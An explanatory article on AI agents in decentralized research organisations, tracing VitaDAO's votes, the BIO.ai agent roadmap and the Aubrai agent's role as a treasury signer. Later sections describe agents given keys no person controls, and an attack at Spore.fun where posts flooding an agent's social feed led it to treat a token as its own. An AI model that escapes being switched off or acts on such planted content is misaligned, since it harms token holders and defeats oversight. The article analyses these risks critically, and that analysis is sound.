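# AI agents in decentralized autonomous research organisations: autonomy, oversight and accountability in practice

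## What a research DAO is and what it means to put an AI agent in one

A decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions by token-weighted votes of its members and keeps its money in wallets or programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A research DAO spends that money on science. Most research DAOs work in biomedicine, and these are often called BioDAOs. Since 2025, several research DAOs have added AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and use tools to take actions such as searching the literature, running code or sending a payment.

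DAOs existed before they were used in science. *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) traces the idea to 2013, when the programmer Vitalik Buterin suggested that companies could evolve into "decentralized autonomous corporations". Every DAO has a treasury, some way of governing it, and a community. The community usually controls the treasury through governance tokens, which can be traded and give their holders votes, generally in proportion to the number held. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) that anyone can buy these tokens anonymously. Voters in a research DAO may therefore not know whether another voter is a biologist, a patient or a speculator.

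### Why anyone would fund science this way

Decentralized science, or DeSci, grew out of the open science movement, which sought to make data, methods and papers public. Yee (2025), in *Revitalising science with blockchain technology*, dates the first blockchain projects for research to the mid-2010s and the take-off to 2021. VitaDAO, a DAO for research on ageing, also began in 2021.

The movement complains that ordinary grants are slow and timid. Unfried (2024), in *Advancing longevity research through decentralized science*, a sympathetic account, reports a wait of 8 to 20 months for a standard project grant from the US National Institutes of Health. It also cites a survey in which half of the scientists spent between a quarter and a half of their time writing applications. People with no stake in blockchains make much the same complaint. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, a report to the US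 president from the head of the White House science office, argues that panels seeking consensus too often fund the least divisive ideas. He also calls the review panel a "liability shield", because it lets a funder attribute a decision to the scientific community when no individual wants to take responsibility for it.

DeSci's remedy is a short proposal, a fast public vote and a wider circle of backers. How much of that needs a blockchain is debatable. Kratsios also describes a privately funded American programme that decided on grants in 48 hours, using half-hour applications, with no significant loss of scientific quality. A vote among anonymous token holders does little about the liability shield and may spread responsibility even more thinly.

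Unfried cites a count of 36 research DAOs in May 2024 and concedes that none was yet truly successful. Yee reached the same conclusion a year later, after a boom in which traders bet on the health benefits of chemical compounds. Unfried also concedes that a few core contributors often hold most of the votes in young DAOs.

### One grant of $75,000

In December 2024, VitaDAO's members voted on whether to put $75,000 into a mouse study proposed by gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation. The foundation wanted to double the remaining lifespan of adult mice by combining several treatments.

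The first step was a proposal, *VDP-158*, which set out how much VitaDAO would pay, what the money was for, and what else VitaDAO would do, such as marketing the project. Members could comment on VitaDAO's forum and answer a poll there by agreeing, disagreeing or asking for revisions.

Next in VitaDAO's procedure, a scientific advisory board reviews research proposals before the token holders do. VitaDAO lists de Grey among the board's current members, so reviewers and applicants can come from the same small circle. Other DAOs arrange this step differently. One plan at ValleyDAO, which funds climate biotechnology, had a working group poll its members on whether to fund a project and then on how much to give it, before the proposal went to the wider community and finally to the token holders.

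The token vote followed, from 5 to 12 December. Holders cast 1.23 million VITA tokens in favour and none against. This was 107% of the quorum, the minimum participation for a vote to count. If the holders of roughly 80,000 of those tokens had not voted, the proposal would have failed for lack of a quorum.

A vote of this kind does not itself move money. The payment usually comes from a multisig, a wallet that pays out only when a set number of its key holders sign, for example four of six. The signers read the result of the vote, then prepare and sign the transaction. In this case the $75,000 "grant" was strictly speaking a purchase, because the money was to go into an auction on Catalyst, a funding site run by the company Molecule, where backers receive tokens in return.

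A set of wallets also cannot sign a contract with a laboratory, so DAOs use a legal wrapper, a registered association or company that signs contracts and holds rights on the DAO's behalf. VitaDAO's members approved the funding for the mouse work before anyone had settled the terms of the research agreement, and that order can matter. In *VDP-125*, gweisha.eth describes an earlier VitaDAO project at the University of Copenhagen. Members had approved $250,000 for a first phase and required a new vote before a second $250,000. But the contract that Molecule's legal team signed for VitaDAO lacked a clause making the funding conditional, so it did not protect the members' right to decide on the second phase.

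In the last step, the DAO or its partner attaches the project's intellectual property to a single token, the IP-NFT, and issues many smaller IP tokens from it. These represent a share in either the governance or the proceeds of that property, depending on the DAO. VitaDAO describes them as ownership or a financial interest. CryoDAO, which funds research on cryopreservation, planned tokens that carry a vote on how the property is used but no ownership or royalties.

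AthenaDAO's *ADP-009* sets out a plan to raise another $75,000, this time for a study of ovarian ageing at a university in Seville. AthenaDAO, which funds women's health research, planned to raise the whole sum by selling 4% of a million tokens, which valued the full supply at just under $1.9 million. Of the money, $68,000 would go to research and $7,000 to a reserve that lets people trade the token. The DAO would keep 82% of the tokens, and the researchers would earn 3% at each of two milestones. Buyers would join a pool with access to the intellectual property, receive regular non-confidential updates and be able to question the researcher. The vote opened and closed within two days, and nobody voted against the proposal.

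By mid-2025 the mouse study's funding page had a new heading, Molecule's *$AUBRAI*, and described $AUBRAI as the first AI agent for longevity research. The tokens were not yet on sale. The page priced the first round of pilot studies at $200,000 and the whole project at $2.5 million, and it stated that the work was not designed to create patentable property within its two to three years. That is odd for an IP token, and buyers would be paying mainly for a say in the project and for the science. By December 2025 the pilot phase was under way, according to the foundation itself, LEVF.

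### What "autonomous" means in the name

People did nearly all the work in that sequence, which is normal. Half of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined vote off-chain, meaning on a website that records votes outside the blockchain, and need a trusted party to carry out what the voters approve. The other half vote on the blockchain, where a program can execute the result.

An off-chain vote is technically advisory. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, would object that voters still make the real decision and trusted members only execute it. Both descriptions are accurate, because signers normally follow the vote but the software doesn't compel them to.

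Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, asked DAO founders and members what "autonomous" meant. Some said it meant less human intervention and more use of tools. Others said it meant freedom from undue outside influence, a sense that also applies to universities and regions and has nothing to do with software. Sharma and colleagues found that the multisig reduces autonomy in the first sense, because it gives a small group control over what happens on the blockchain.

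That group of signers is also a safeguard. Pahari and colleagues describe an attack on a DAO called Synthetify, in which one user gathered enough voting power to pass a proposal that sent themselves the treasury. Because the vote was on-chain, the transfer didn't need a signer's approval.

VitaDAO describes itself on its website as "The autonomous organization solving aging" and hopes to use automation to remove human error and bias from research. The $75,000 vote, however, shows that it operates as a fairly conventional funder with an unusual electorate.

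### What an AI agent adds

DAOs have always used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that take prescribed actions when set conditions are met. A contract might pay a laboratory's rent on the first of each month and add a late fee when due, but someone has to foresee each case and write it into the code. An AI agent can handle cases that nobody wrote down, so it can take steps that used to need a person. It can read forty papers and pick a hypothesis, or compare two proposals and prefer one. If someone gives it tokens or a key, it can also vote or sign.

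Most agents in use do only part of one step. Molecule's *The Age of the Independent Scientist Has Arrived* describes an assistant named MIRA that keeps re-reading a project's non-confidential data, suggests improvements and updates a rating of the project's maturity. Kratsios imagines a scientific economy in which agents post bounties, bid for work and hire robotic laboratories, while people choose the goals and settle ambiguous results. Kratsios writes that none of this exists yet in a mature form.

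The human-led layer of an organisation's work is the part in which people make the binding choices, even if software helps them. The autonomous agent layer is the part in which agents choose and act without a person approving each step. Most organisations that have added agents have both layers, so "human-led" and "autonomous" describe individual powers better than whole organisations.

### Six questions

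Suppose a DAO that funds research on hearing loss sets up an agent that reads new papers every night. One morning the agent posts a complete request on the DAO's forum for $75,000 to test a drug on damaged ear cells. Nobody asked for that drug, and nobody checked the text before it was posted. The agent owns no tokens and no key. We can work out what powers it has by asking six questions.

| Question | What it asks | In the invented DAO |
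|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Who writes the hypothesis or request that others must respond to | The agent, alone |
| Who judges? | Who assesses whether the science is sound | Three human experts, with a literature summary from the agent |
| Who decides? | Whose choice commits the money | Token holders; the agent has no vote |
| Who executes? | Who pays, signs and runs the experiment | The multisig signers, the legal wrapper and a laboratory |
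| Who can stop it? | Who can halt the work before the harm is done | The experts and signers, by refusing; the operator, by switching the agent off |
| Who answers? | Who must explain, repair or pay afterwards | The legal wrapper, so far as its contracts reach |

This agent is fully autonomous in making proposals but has no power over decisions. The label "AI-driven" would therefore be accurate only for the table's row on proposing, and "human-led" only for its row on deciding.

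An agent without a vote can still have influence. Balietti and colleagues analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023. The option that a proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. The author's own tokens account for part of that advantage. In ballots where both the author and others voted, excluding those tokens cut it from 45.6 points to 29.7. These are associations, and good proposals may simply attract votes from both their authors and everyone else. The figures also don't show how voters treat a machine's proposal, especially when the agent casts no vote for them to follow. Still, an agent that can write a ballot every night could set much of the agenda, because whoever writes the ballot decides what is voted on.

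One real scheme, Bio.xyz and VitaDAO's *The Longevity Hypothesis Challenge*, divided the powers more cautiously. Researchers competed for up to $100,000 with ideas for combating ageing. They could use Aubrai, the agent from the mouse study's funding page, to test and sharpen a proposal before submitting it. The agent had no part in the decision, as a committee reviewed the entries and de Grey made the final selection. Molecule describes PeptAI, a project on peptide drugs, more loosely as "an AI agent with a human in the lead", which leaves open whether the human leads on choosing the hypothesis, spending the money, or both.

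### Stopping it in time, and answering for it afterwards

Oversight and accountability, the last two rows of the table, are easy to confuse. Oversight means someone can see what is happening and stop it in time, while accountability means someone must explain it, repair it or pay for it afterwards.

DAOs use several oversight mechanisms. Some impose a delay between a proposal and the vote, so that members can notice an attack and organise against it. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, 11 DAOs wait between one and seven days and 8 do not wait at all. Many DAOs give a person or committee a veto. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoes make a DAO safer but cripple its promise of decentralized governance. Any DAO with an agent faces the same trade-off. DAOs with agents can also use human checkpoints, where work stops until a person approves or redirects it.

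None of this settles who is accountable for a mistake. Suppose the hearing-loss agent misread a toxicity study, the experts missed the error, and the laboratory spent $75,000 on a drug that kills ear cells. Both the experts and the people who signed the payment could have stopped it. A public ledger shows who signed, and a log of the agent's steps may show where it misread the study, so the error can probably be explained. Recovering the money is harder, because the agent has only what somebody put in its wallet, the token holders may be anonymous, and the experts only gave advice.

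## VitaDAO: people fund the research, and a plan adds agents

The *BIO.ai Roadmap* is an undated plan to hand most of the work of research DAOs to AI agents. VitaDAO, where people still make the decisions, was suggested as the first test site. Its record shows the problems the agents were supposed to fix.

### From an idea to a payment

Under VitaDAO's rules, a proposal begins as an idea on the forum or on the chat service Discord. It needs at least ten people to signal support, and it lapses if fewer than five have voted within three days. The proposer then writes a formal version with a poll. To reach a token vote, that version needs at least ten votes with "agree" in the lead, the backing of two working-group leads, and seven days without a significant change. The token vote lasts seven days and needs a majority and a quorum of 5% of the tokens in circulation. Then five of the multisig's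 nine signers must approve the payment.

Small operating expenses skip most of this process. Two stewards, who lead working groups, can approve up to $10,000, and an advisory committee called VitaCore can approve up to $25,000. Larger sums need a forum poll, and those of $50,000 or more also need a token vote. Token holders vote on every research investment, whatever its size.

*The potential of DAOs for funding and collaborative development in the life sciences* (Fantaccini, Grassi and Rampoldi, 2024) describes VitaDAO's scientific review. Two or three members form a squad around a project and gather data, meeting notes and the applicant's answers in one file. Three to five senior reviewers, who come from the scientific advisory board or specialise in business or intellectual property, then assess the file. They keep their assessments secret until the review is over. The squad posts the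 formal proposal on the forum only if the reviewers are positive.

A senior reviewer earned a flat fee of 500 VITA per project, about $600 at the November 2022 price. A member who brought in a worthwhile project earned the same fee.

Members sometimes turn projects down, as they did with Fission Pharma, a drug project first proposed as an investment in an outside company. Its backers took the criticism into account and reworked it into a $250,000 company-building project, which then won a VitaDAO forum poll 16 to 1. Another DAO offered a further $83,333 for extra experiments in exchange for a share of the IP-NFT.

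### What the *Nature Biotechnology* study found

Fantaccini and colleagues published their account of VitaDAO in *Nature Biotechnology*. To get into its Discord server, one of them paid about $12 for ten VITA tokens, which carried 0.000072% of the voting power. In January 2023 they interviewed ten people for about an hour each, and they read the white paper and hundreds of exchanges between members.

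Fantaccini and colleagues found several advantages. Members both own and run the organisation, which reduces the usual conflict between owners and managers. Applicants get detailed criticism before an experiment starts, which one interviewee compared to free peer review. A drug company can buy a project's intellectual property without buying a whole startup around it. Fantaccini and colleagues also list drawbacks: control by the wealthiest token holders, limited participation, fraud, and doubt about whether holders are personally liable for a DAO's debts. Universities were also wary of the money, and researchers became more willing to talk once they heard it would arrive in dollars or euros.

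The interviews mostly reflect insiders' views. Seven of the ten interviewees were founding members, all ten belonged to working groups, and none was a rejected applicant. Fantaccini joined VitaDAO's advisory board at the end of 2023, after the study was complete. The study also has no turnout figures to support its warning about wealthy holders, so we have to look at the votes themselves for numbers.

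### Thirteen voters

In June 2024, *VDP-148 Blueprint for Sustainable Growth*, by alexdobrin, PaulHaas and Alex, proposed a group of up to seven "Guardians" from the top 1% of voting power. Guardians would hire and dismiss the heads of VitaDAO's two operating units, set budget limits and veto spending that strayed from the DAO's mission. Guardians who performed badly would lose some of their voting power. Token holders approved the proposal with 97.9% of the vote.

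The plan called for holders to elect exactly five Guardians by spreading their votes across the candidates. VitaDAO's *VDP-155* (2024) instead put four candidates forward for approval as a group. Thirteen voters cast 5.09 million VITA, about 22% of the tokens in circulation. Some may have cast votes delegated by other holders, so the total could represent more than thirteen people. Even so, the seven largest voters must have cast more than half the votes.

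Such concentration is normal for DAOs. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) reports that in 17 of 21 DAOs, fewer than ten participants controlled a majority of the voting power.

Turnout at VitaDAO also varies widely. In January 2025, a plan to bring in a Swiss association as its legal steward reached 104% of the quorum. That September, *VDP-163*, which committed $50,000 to a University of Exeter professor's work on a drug for worn spinal discs, drew more than five times as many tokens. Nobody voted against either proposal.

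Holders were more divided over a plan to give themselves BIO, the token of the Bio Protocol funding platform. VitaDAO recorded 68.2% against the first version. A revised version, VitaDAO's *VDP-161.1* (2025), then passed without opposition.

| Vote | Date | VITA cast | Approximate share of circulating tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDP-148, create the Guardians | June 2024 | 5.43 million | 24% |
| VDP-155, approve four Guardians | August 2024 | 5.09 million | 22% |
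| VDP-158, mouse study | December 2024 | 1.23 million | 5% |
| VDP-160, Swiss association | January 2025 | 1.20 million | 5% |
| VDP-161.1, BIO tokens for members | February 2025 | 2.13 million | 9% |
| VDP-163, spinal-disc drug | September 2025 | 6.62 million | 29% |

The shares are based on the 5% quorum, which was about 1.15 million VITA in this period. The thirteen voters in August 2024 cast an average of about 390,000 VITA each. If other votes were similar, a few large holders not voting would be enough to explain the low figures in the table.

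VitaDAO has tried to improve its voting. Members used to watch how stewards voted and copy them, so *VDP-70* hid the running tally until a vote closed. VitaDAO also used quadratic voting to choose four projects in its VitaLabs programme, and *About VitaLabs* describes this method as favouring projects with broad support. In the usual form, a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 10,000 tokens count as 100 votes. But a holder who splits those tokens equally among 100 wallets gets ten votes from each, or 1,000 in all. The method therefore works only if someone can tell which wallets belong to the same person.

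The forum polls had this weakness in a cruder form. In *VDP-93* (2023), White and Singh proposed more checks on proposals before the token vote. One commenter replied that anybody could open several forum accounts, spend ten minutes reading on each, and block a proposal or force it through. The commenter had seen this happen a few times and called the forum stage "fundamentally broken".

White and Singh complained that there were so many proposals that only contributors who worked mostly full-time could keep up with them all. That problem has since faded. Proposal numbers rose from 93 to 148 in roughly a year, but took about another fifteen months to reach 164. By June 2026, VitaDAO's general discussion board had three threads from that year, with one reply between them. Some of the discussion may have moved to Discord.

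VitaDAO had backed about 20 projects when its *VDP-102* was posted in 2023, and more than 30 by summer 2026, according to VitaDAO (2026). The total in dollars is less clear. The undated blog post *VitaDAO and Immortality* repeats a figure of more than $2.5 million from VitaDAO's website, but the site counted only 14 projects then, so the total must be higher now. Individual stakes are often small, and several startups on VitaDAO's project list received $50,000 or $100,000. By comparison, *VitaDAO 2024-2025 Mandate proposal*, by Dobrin, Kohlhaas and colleagues, set a budget of $2.5 million for the whole organisation.

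### A $500,000 loan

*VDP-164*, from the second half of 2025, proposed a much larger sum than those stakes. VitaDAO would lend $500,000 to ARTAN Bio, a company it already backed. ARTAN is developing a gene therapy for mutations that put a stop signal in the middle of a gene, causing the cell to make a shortened protein that doesn't work. The therapy supplies a modified RNA molecule that lets the cell read past the false stop.

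The loan was to pay for manufacturing and for early toxicology studies in monkeys. The main argument for it was avoiding delay. ARTAN had a production slot at the manufacturer Lonza, and according to the proposal, any delay would set the programme back six months. With the money, the first human trial could begin by early 2027, though the company would need another $1.5 million to $2 million first.

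Members had little information for judging the loan itself. They were asked whether to approve $500,000, to be paid out immediately and "recovered in a further fundraise". The question included no interest rate, repayment date or collateral, and didn't cover what would happen if the fundraise failed. An earlier VitaDAO proposal for a $580,000 loan to a partner foundation had at least secured the money against shares in the companies the foundation would fund. The case for ARTAN also relied on the company's own account of its progress, with no reviewer's assessment.

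It is unclear whether the loan ever reached a token vote. The forum poll shows "0 voters", but that count is unreliable, because the poll on *VDP-93* shows the same even though a commenter there says they voted. A vote tracker offers a better clue. In March 2026 it listed *VDP-163* as VitaDAO's only vote, and did not list *VDP-164*.

ARTAN did raise money, closing a $1 million seed round in mid-2026 led by its own co-founder Michael Torres. In its report on the round, VitaDAO credits its earlier funding for the tests in cells and doesn't mention a loan. It expects the first human study in late 2027 or early 2028, up to a year later than promised in the proposal.

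ARTAN's project has its own IP token, VITARNA, whose holders vote on research priorities and spending. Participation is even lower there. VitaRNA's *VRNAP-4 Token Mint Proposal for $1M Research Funding* (2024) drew eight voters with about 61,000 tokens, roughly 1% of the 5 million that VitaDAO had planned to issue.

### The plan to rebuild research DAOs around agents

The *BIO.ai Roadmap* says research DAOs are slow to find projects because they rely on members to suggest them and then have to negotiate with universities. It also says members have little to do except vote on a core group's proposals, "without significant governance or oversight".

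VitaDAO's record supports the second complaint. Thirteen voters approved the people who set the budgets, and at one stage only VitaCore members could create a token vote, according to VitaDAO's *How to Vote on Snapshot*. The first complaint is also plausible, but it fits poorly with White and Singh's 2023 observation that members already had more proposals than they could read.

The plan's answer is a chain of five kinds of agent, with the community making one choice in the middle.

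| Stage | Job | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor agents | Read papers and add facts to a shared database | Possible review, marked "TBD" |
| Consumer agents | Find gaps in the database and write hypotheses | Optional expert review |
| Community | Picks the hypotheses to fund | Vote, bet or buy tokens |
| Designer agents | Plan experiments on computers, cells or animals | No approval specified |
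| Contract agents | Draft agreements, get quotes from laboratories and arrange supplies | No approval specified |
| IP agents | Manage patents and update the IP-NFT | No approval specified |

The shared database is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked statements such as "gene X encodes protein Y". One contributor agent would search sources such as PubMed and extract candidate statements. A second would filter them and write the accepted ones to the graph, possibly on a blockchain. The *BIO.ai Roadmap* says a person "could provide oversight" of this second step, but leaves that undecided and excludes it from the first version of the software. It suggests that a DAO might instead choose which types of knowledge to collect. In that case, nobody would check individual facts, although every later agent depends on them.

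Consumer agents would look for unexplored links in the graph, such as a compound that might affect a disease pathway. A language model would turn each link into a one-sentence proposal. In the "one-click" mode, meant for amateurs, the agent would publish the proposal on a blockchain with no human step. Experts might review "high-value or complex projects", but the plan doesn't define these or require the review.

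The community then chooses by token vote, prediction market or bonding curve. A prediction market lets people bet on whether a hypothesis will succeed, so it can reward good scientific judgement if somebody eventually runs the experiment. A bonding curve is a program that sells tokens at a price that rises as more people buy, so early buyers profit when later buyers arrive, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

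Some contributors to the plan wanted to begin with large numbers of hypotheses, many of them poor, and let markets filter them. That would make ideas very easy to produce but leave the time-consuming work of reading them carefully to people who were already short of time. Others have since proposed AI voters to raise low turnout, which would also give AI part of the choice.

After that choice, the plan requires no further approval from a person, even for designing animal experiments and signing up laboratories.

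### What the reward scheme pays for

To run an agent, an operator would have to stake tokens, meaning lock them up as a deposit. Rewards would be a yearly percentage of that deposit. For the first week or two, every contributing agent might earn a flat rate of, for example, 40% a year. After that, the *BIO.ai Roadmap* sets these rates:

| Contribution | Yearly reward | On a $1,000 deposit held for a year |
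|---|---|---|
| Adding to the knowledge graph | 100–200% | $1,000–2,000 |
| Open hypotheses, which the DAO owns | 200–300% | $2,000–3,000 |
| Closed hypotheses that win funding | 1,000–2,000% | $10,000–20,000 |

The dollar figures ignore compounding and changes in the token's price.

The agents' scheme mostly rewards people for the capital they stake. Someone who stakes $100,000 would earn a hundred times as much as someone who stakes $1,000 and contributes the same hypothesis at the same rate. A sensible operator would therefore deposit as much as possible and then do whatever was needed to qualify. VitaDAO pays reviewers a flat fee, which doesn't create this incentive.

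The plan also rewards secrecy. An operator who keeps a hypothesis closed gives up the open reward for a chance at the larger one. Staying closed has the higher expected reward once the chance of funding exceeds a threshold between 10% and 30%, depending on where the rates fall within their ranges. The plan promises "verifiably open science", but it would push operators to withhold the ideas they thought most likely to win funding.

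The largest reward depends on winning funding, which happens before anyone has tested the hypothesis. In one version of the scheme, operators must stake VITA, so they would already be among the voters who choose what to fund, and the plan has no rule against voting for one's own hypothesis. With turnout as low as VitaDAO's, a few well-funded operators could have a large influence on the result. Operators would also get a share if a hypothesis led to valuable intellectual property, which ties some of their pay to results, but the plan doesn't set the size of that share.

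The suggested performance measures for contributor agents are mostly counts of references gathered and entries accepted, along with tests for duplicates and errors. The reward schedule includes nothing for finding a mistake in the graph or removing a retracted paper, so operators would have much more reason to add material than to clean it up.

The *BIO.ai Roadmap* does offer some safeguards:

- Duplicate checks would stop the simplest kind of spam.
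- Confidence scores would hold back doubtful entries, though it isn't settled who or what would check the scores.
- Blockchain records would show where an entry came from, which is useful for tracing an error but doesn't make the entry true.
- Each hypothesis would come with a log of the steps behind it, so an expert could find the faulty one, if an expert looked.

Unlike many staking systems, this plan does not take away part of the deposit for bad work. Such a penalty could have made the deposit the strongest safeguard. VitaDAO's human Guardians were to risk some of their voting power if they performed badly, while an agent's operator would risk only a fall in the token's price.

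At 1,000% a year, deposits of $250,000 would earn $2.5 million, as much as VitaDAO's 2024–25 budget. The plan doesn't identify a source for this money. If the DAO issued new tokens to cover it, existing holders would bear the cost because their own tokens would lose value.

### What was built

By August 2025 the route had become shorter. In *Building the Hypothesis-to-IP Flywheel*, published on Molecule's website, Rolli (2025) announced that the first "BioAgents" on Bio Protocol would post their hypotheses to ResearchHub. Scientists there would review them for bounties in the site's token, RSC. Once reviewers had refined and validated a hypothesis, it would become a set of IP tokens on Molecule, and selling those tokens would help fund the experiments.

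This fixes one of the roadmap's weaknesses by making review by scientists a regular, paid step. This version keeps the knowledge graph but drops the staking rewards and the designer, contract and IP agents. It also drops the token vote, so whoever buys the tokens chooses what to fund.

In Rolli's scheme, the tokens come before the experiment and the intellectual property is "tradable from day one", so "validated" can only mean that reviewers found the idea convincing. Rolli doesn't explain how many reviewers that takes, or who declares that a hypothesis has passed. VitaDAO's older procedure is slower but clearer about who decides, since its senior reviewers give that verdict.

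The announcement described what the agents would do at launch, but VitaDAO itself changed less than the roadmap had proposed. In 2026, its website still describes the same expert review and token vote. VitaDAO has added Terminal, an AI tool for searching its research and governance data, and an interface that lets outside agents connect. *The Longevist*, its journal of selected preprints, has paused while VitaDAO builds an agent to select them. All of these jobs involve reading and sorting. The agent Aubrai went furthest beyond them when it became one of six signers on a treasury wallet.

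## Aubrai: an AI agent as one of six treasury signers

Aubrai is an AI agent that answers questions and suggests hypotheses about ageing. VitaDAO developed it with help from Bio Protocol. Its training material includes unpublished data from Aubrey de Grey's laboratory and whatever researchers tell it on social media, in messaging groups and on its own website. In August 2025, holders of Bio Protocol's BIO token voted to launch a token for Aubrai, set up a treasury and make the agent one of six signers on the treasury's wallet.

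### A single vote on the whole plan

In *BIOPSY-26*, zeusxbt.eth proposed the plan. Voting opened the same day, 21 August, and closed on the 24th. Holders cast 111.33 million BIO in favour and none against, which was 168% of the quorum. The ballot combined the token sale, the wallet, the division of the tokens and two new legal entities (a Swiss association to carry out votes and an American company to own the intellectual property). Holders had to accept or reject everything together, even if they wanted the token but objected to an AI agent among the signers.

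Under the plan, VitaDAO would choose two of the six signers, and BIO and Molecule would choose one each. The agent would be the fifth signer, and a "guardian" from the new Aubrai association would be the sixth. The plan gives the guardian no extra powers. Any four signers could release a payment.

The plan created two million AUBRAI tokens:

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
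| Public buyers | 20% | 400,000 | Sold on Bio's launchpad |
| VitaDAO | 22% | 440,000 | Half at launch, half over four years |
| First funders of the mouse study | 20.1% | 402,000 | Half at launch, half over four years |
| Treasury | 15% | 300,000 | Held in the DAO's multisig |
| LEV Foundation | 10% | 200,000 | Over four years, with none in the first |
| BIO | 6.9% | 138,000 | All at launch |
| Trading pool | 6% | 120,000 | Lets people buy and sell the token |

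AUBRAI holders would later decide whether to give the agent more powers, so the table also shows who would have a say. Public buyers would start with about a quarter of the tokens outside the treasury and the trading pool. If only unlocked tokens could vote, their share would be about 42%. Either way, the project's own backers would have a majority. Bio Protocol could also buy more tokens in the same transaction that opened the trading pool, before anyone else could trade there.

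### How the agent signs

Each blockchain account has a private key, a secret number that produces its signatures. Anyone who knows the number can empty the account. A language model is a poor place to keep the key, because a cleverly written message might make the model output it, and a developer with access to the model's files could copy it.

Aubrai's plan therefore puts the key in a trusted execution environment. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, describe this as a sealed part of a computer's hardware. Neither the operating system nor the machine's administrator can read or change what is inside. The hardware can also produce proof that it is running the expected program.

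For Aubrai, a signature would work like this:

1. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase creates an account for the agent and keeps the private key in its own sealed hardware. Neither the team nor the agent can see the key.
2. When the agent is to act, its software sends Coinbase a request with an API key, which is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another.
3. A policy determines which actions that API key may request. The plan mentions minting proof-of-invention tokens, burning tokens and transferring tokens.
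4. If the policy allows the request, the sealed hardware signs the transaction.

At launch, the policy would allow only the minting of proof-of-invention tokens, and only for hypotheses above a quality threshold. Token holders could later approve transfers, burns and other actions.

This design protects the private key well, but it gives control over the agent's signature to whoever holds the API key or can edit the policy. Someone with the API key could request any permitted action, whether or not the agent had chosen it, and the same valid signature would appear on the blockchain. Someone able to edit the policy could permit more actions. zeusxbt.eth doesn't say who holds the API key, who can edit the policy or who sets the quality threshold. The most likely candidates are the AI developer from VitaDAO and the head of AI from BIO, both listed as team members on Bio Protocol's launchpad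 page.

The same page places the agent's program inside a second trusted execution environment, on a service called Phala Cloud. If the API key existed only there, nobody would need to handle it from day to day. But the program will need updates, and whoever can install them can change what the agent does. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues described three ways to control updates: a single key, a multisig or a DAO's on-chain rules. Aubrai's plan doesn't specify which of these it would use.

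A vote to widen the agent's powers would have the same weakness. A person would still have to edit the policy at Coinbase to put the vote into effect. The plan requires four signatures for a payment but specifies no similar check on that edit.

### What the sixth signature is worth

Suppose the policy did let the agent sign treasury payments. Each of the other five signers either signs or refuses, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The agent's signature changes the outcome only if exactly three of the five have signed. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so this happens in 10 of the 32 combinations, or about 31%.

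By this measure the agent is as powerful as any person on the wallet. But the calculation treats every combination as equally likely, and VitaDAO's two signers would probably act together. If they always did, there would be 16 combinations, and the agent would be decisive in four of them, or 25%. These are the three where VitaDAO and exactly one other signer agree, and the one where BIO, Molecule and the guardian agree without VitaDAO.

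Under the launch policy, the agent can't sign payments, so four of the five human signers must approve each one. Any two people can therefore block a payment, whereas it would take three refusals if all six signers were active. VitaDAO's two signers could together veto any payment, and the loss of two people's keys would freeze the treasury.

An agent that signed every request would have the opposite effect, because three people would then be enough to make a payment. Whoever controls the agent's policy can therefore decide whether a payment needs three or four of the five human signers, without changing the wallet's formal rule. If that person worked for VitaDAO, VitaDAO would in effect have three of the four signatures needed for a payment. The plan doesn't require the guardian to be independent of VitaDAO either.

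The best argument for an agent signer is that it could check the human signers. It could refuse to sign any payment whose amount or recipient did not match the vote that authorised it, though a simple program could do this more reliably than a language model. The model would be more useful for questions of judgement, such as whether a laboratory's report shows that it has reached a milestone. But it would have to rely on documents written by the people requesting the money, who could word them to influence the model.

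### Agents that nobody can switch off

Some developers want to go much further and give agents keys that no person controls. Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten public talks. The main motive was distrust of other people. One developer said investors trust an agent with its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens.

If no person can interfere with the agent, its owners can't steal from it, but nobody can stop it when it makes a mistake either. A kill switch would make it possible to stop the agent, but investors would again have to trust whoever held the switch. An interviewee added that it is technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good.

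Spore.fun is an experiment in which agents issue tokens and produce new agents. As a compromise, its developers added a kill switch that stops an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but a harmful agent with a rising token price would keep running. Other interviewees preferred human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a multisig that could freeze an agent.

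The interviewees were mostly builders, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. The study is therefore better evidence of how these people think than of how often their agents fail. It does include one useful example of failure, also at Spore.fun, where attackers filled an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

Aubrai learns from social media too. Under its launch policy, a similar attack could at worst make it mint worthless hypotheses. The risk would be far greater under the roadmap on Bio Protocol's launchpad page, which promised "unrestricted transaction execution and full financial autonomy" for the last quarter of 2025. The roadmap calls this stage "semi-autonomous" and doesn't mention the token-holder approval that BIOPSY-26 required for any such expansion.

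As approved, Aubrai was easy to stop. The team could withdraw the API key or tighten the policy, and Coinbase could presumably close the account. Being able to stop the agent this way requires AUBRAI holders to trust the team and Coinbase, which seems justified because the agent is a treasury signer.

### What a proof of invention proves

At launch, the agent was permitted only to mint proof-of-invention tokens. To mint one, a program turns the text of a hypothesis into a hash, a short code that changes if even one letter of the text changes, and records it on a blockchain called Base. Anyone who later produces the original text can show that it existed by the date the hash was recorded. The token can't prove that the idea is true or new, or that the person who typed it thought of it first.

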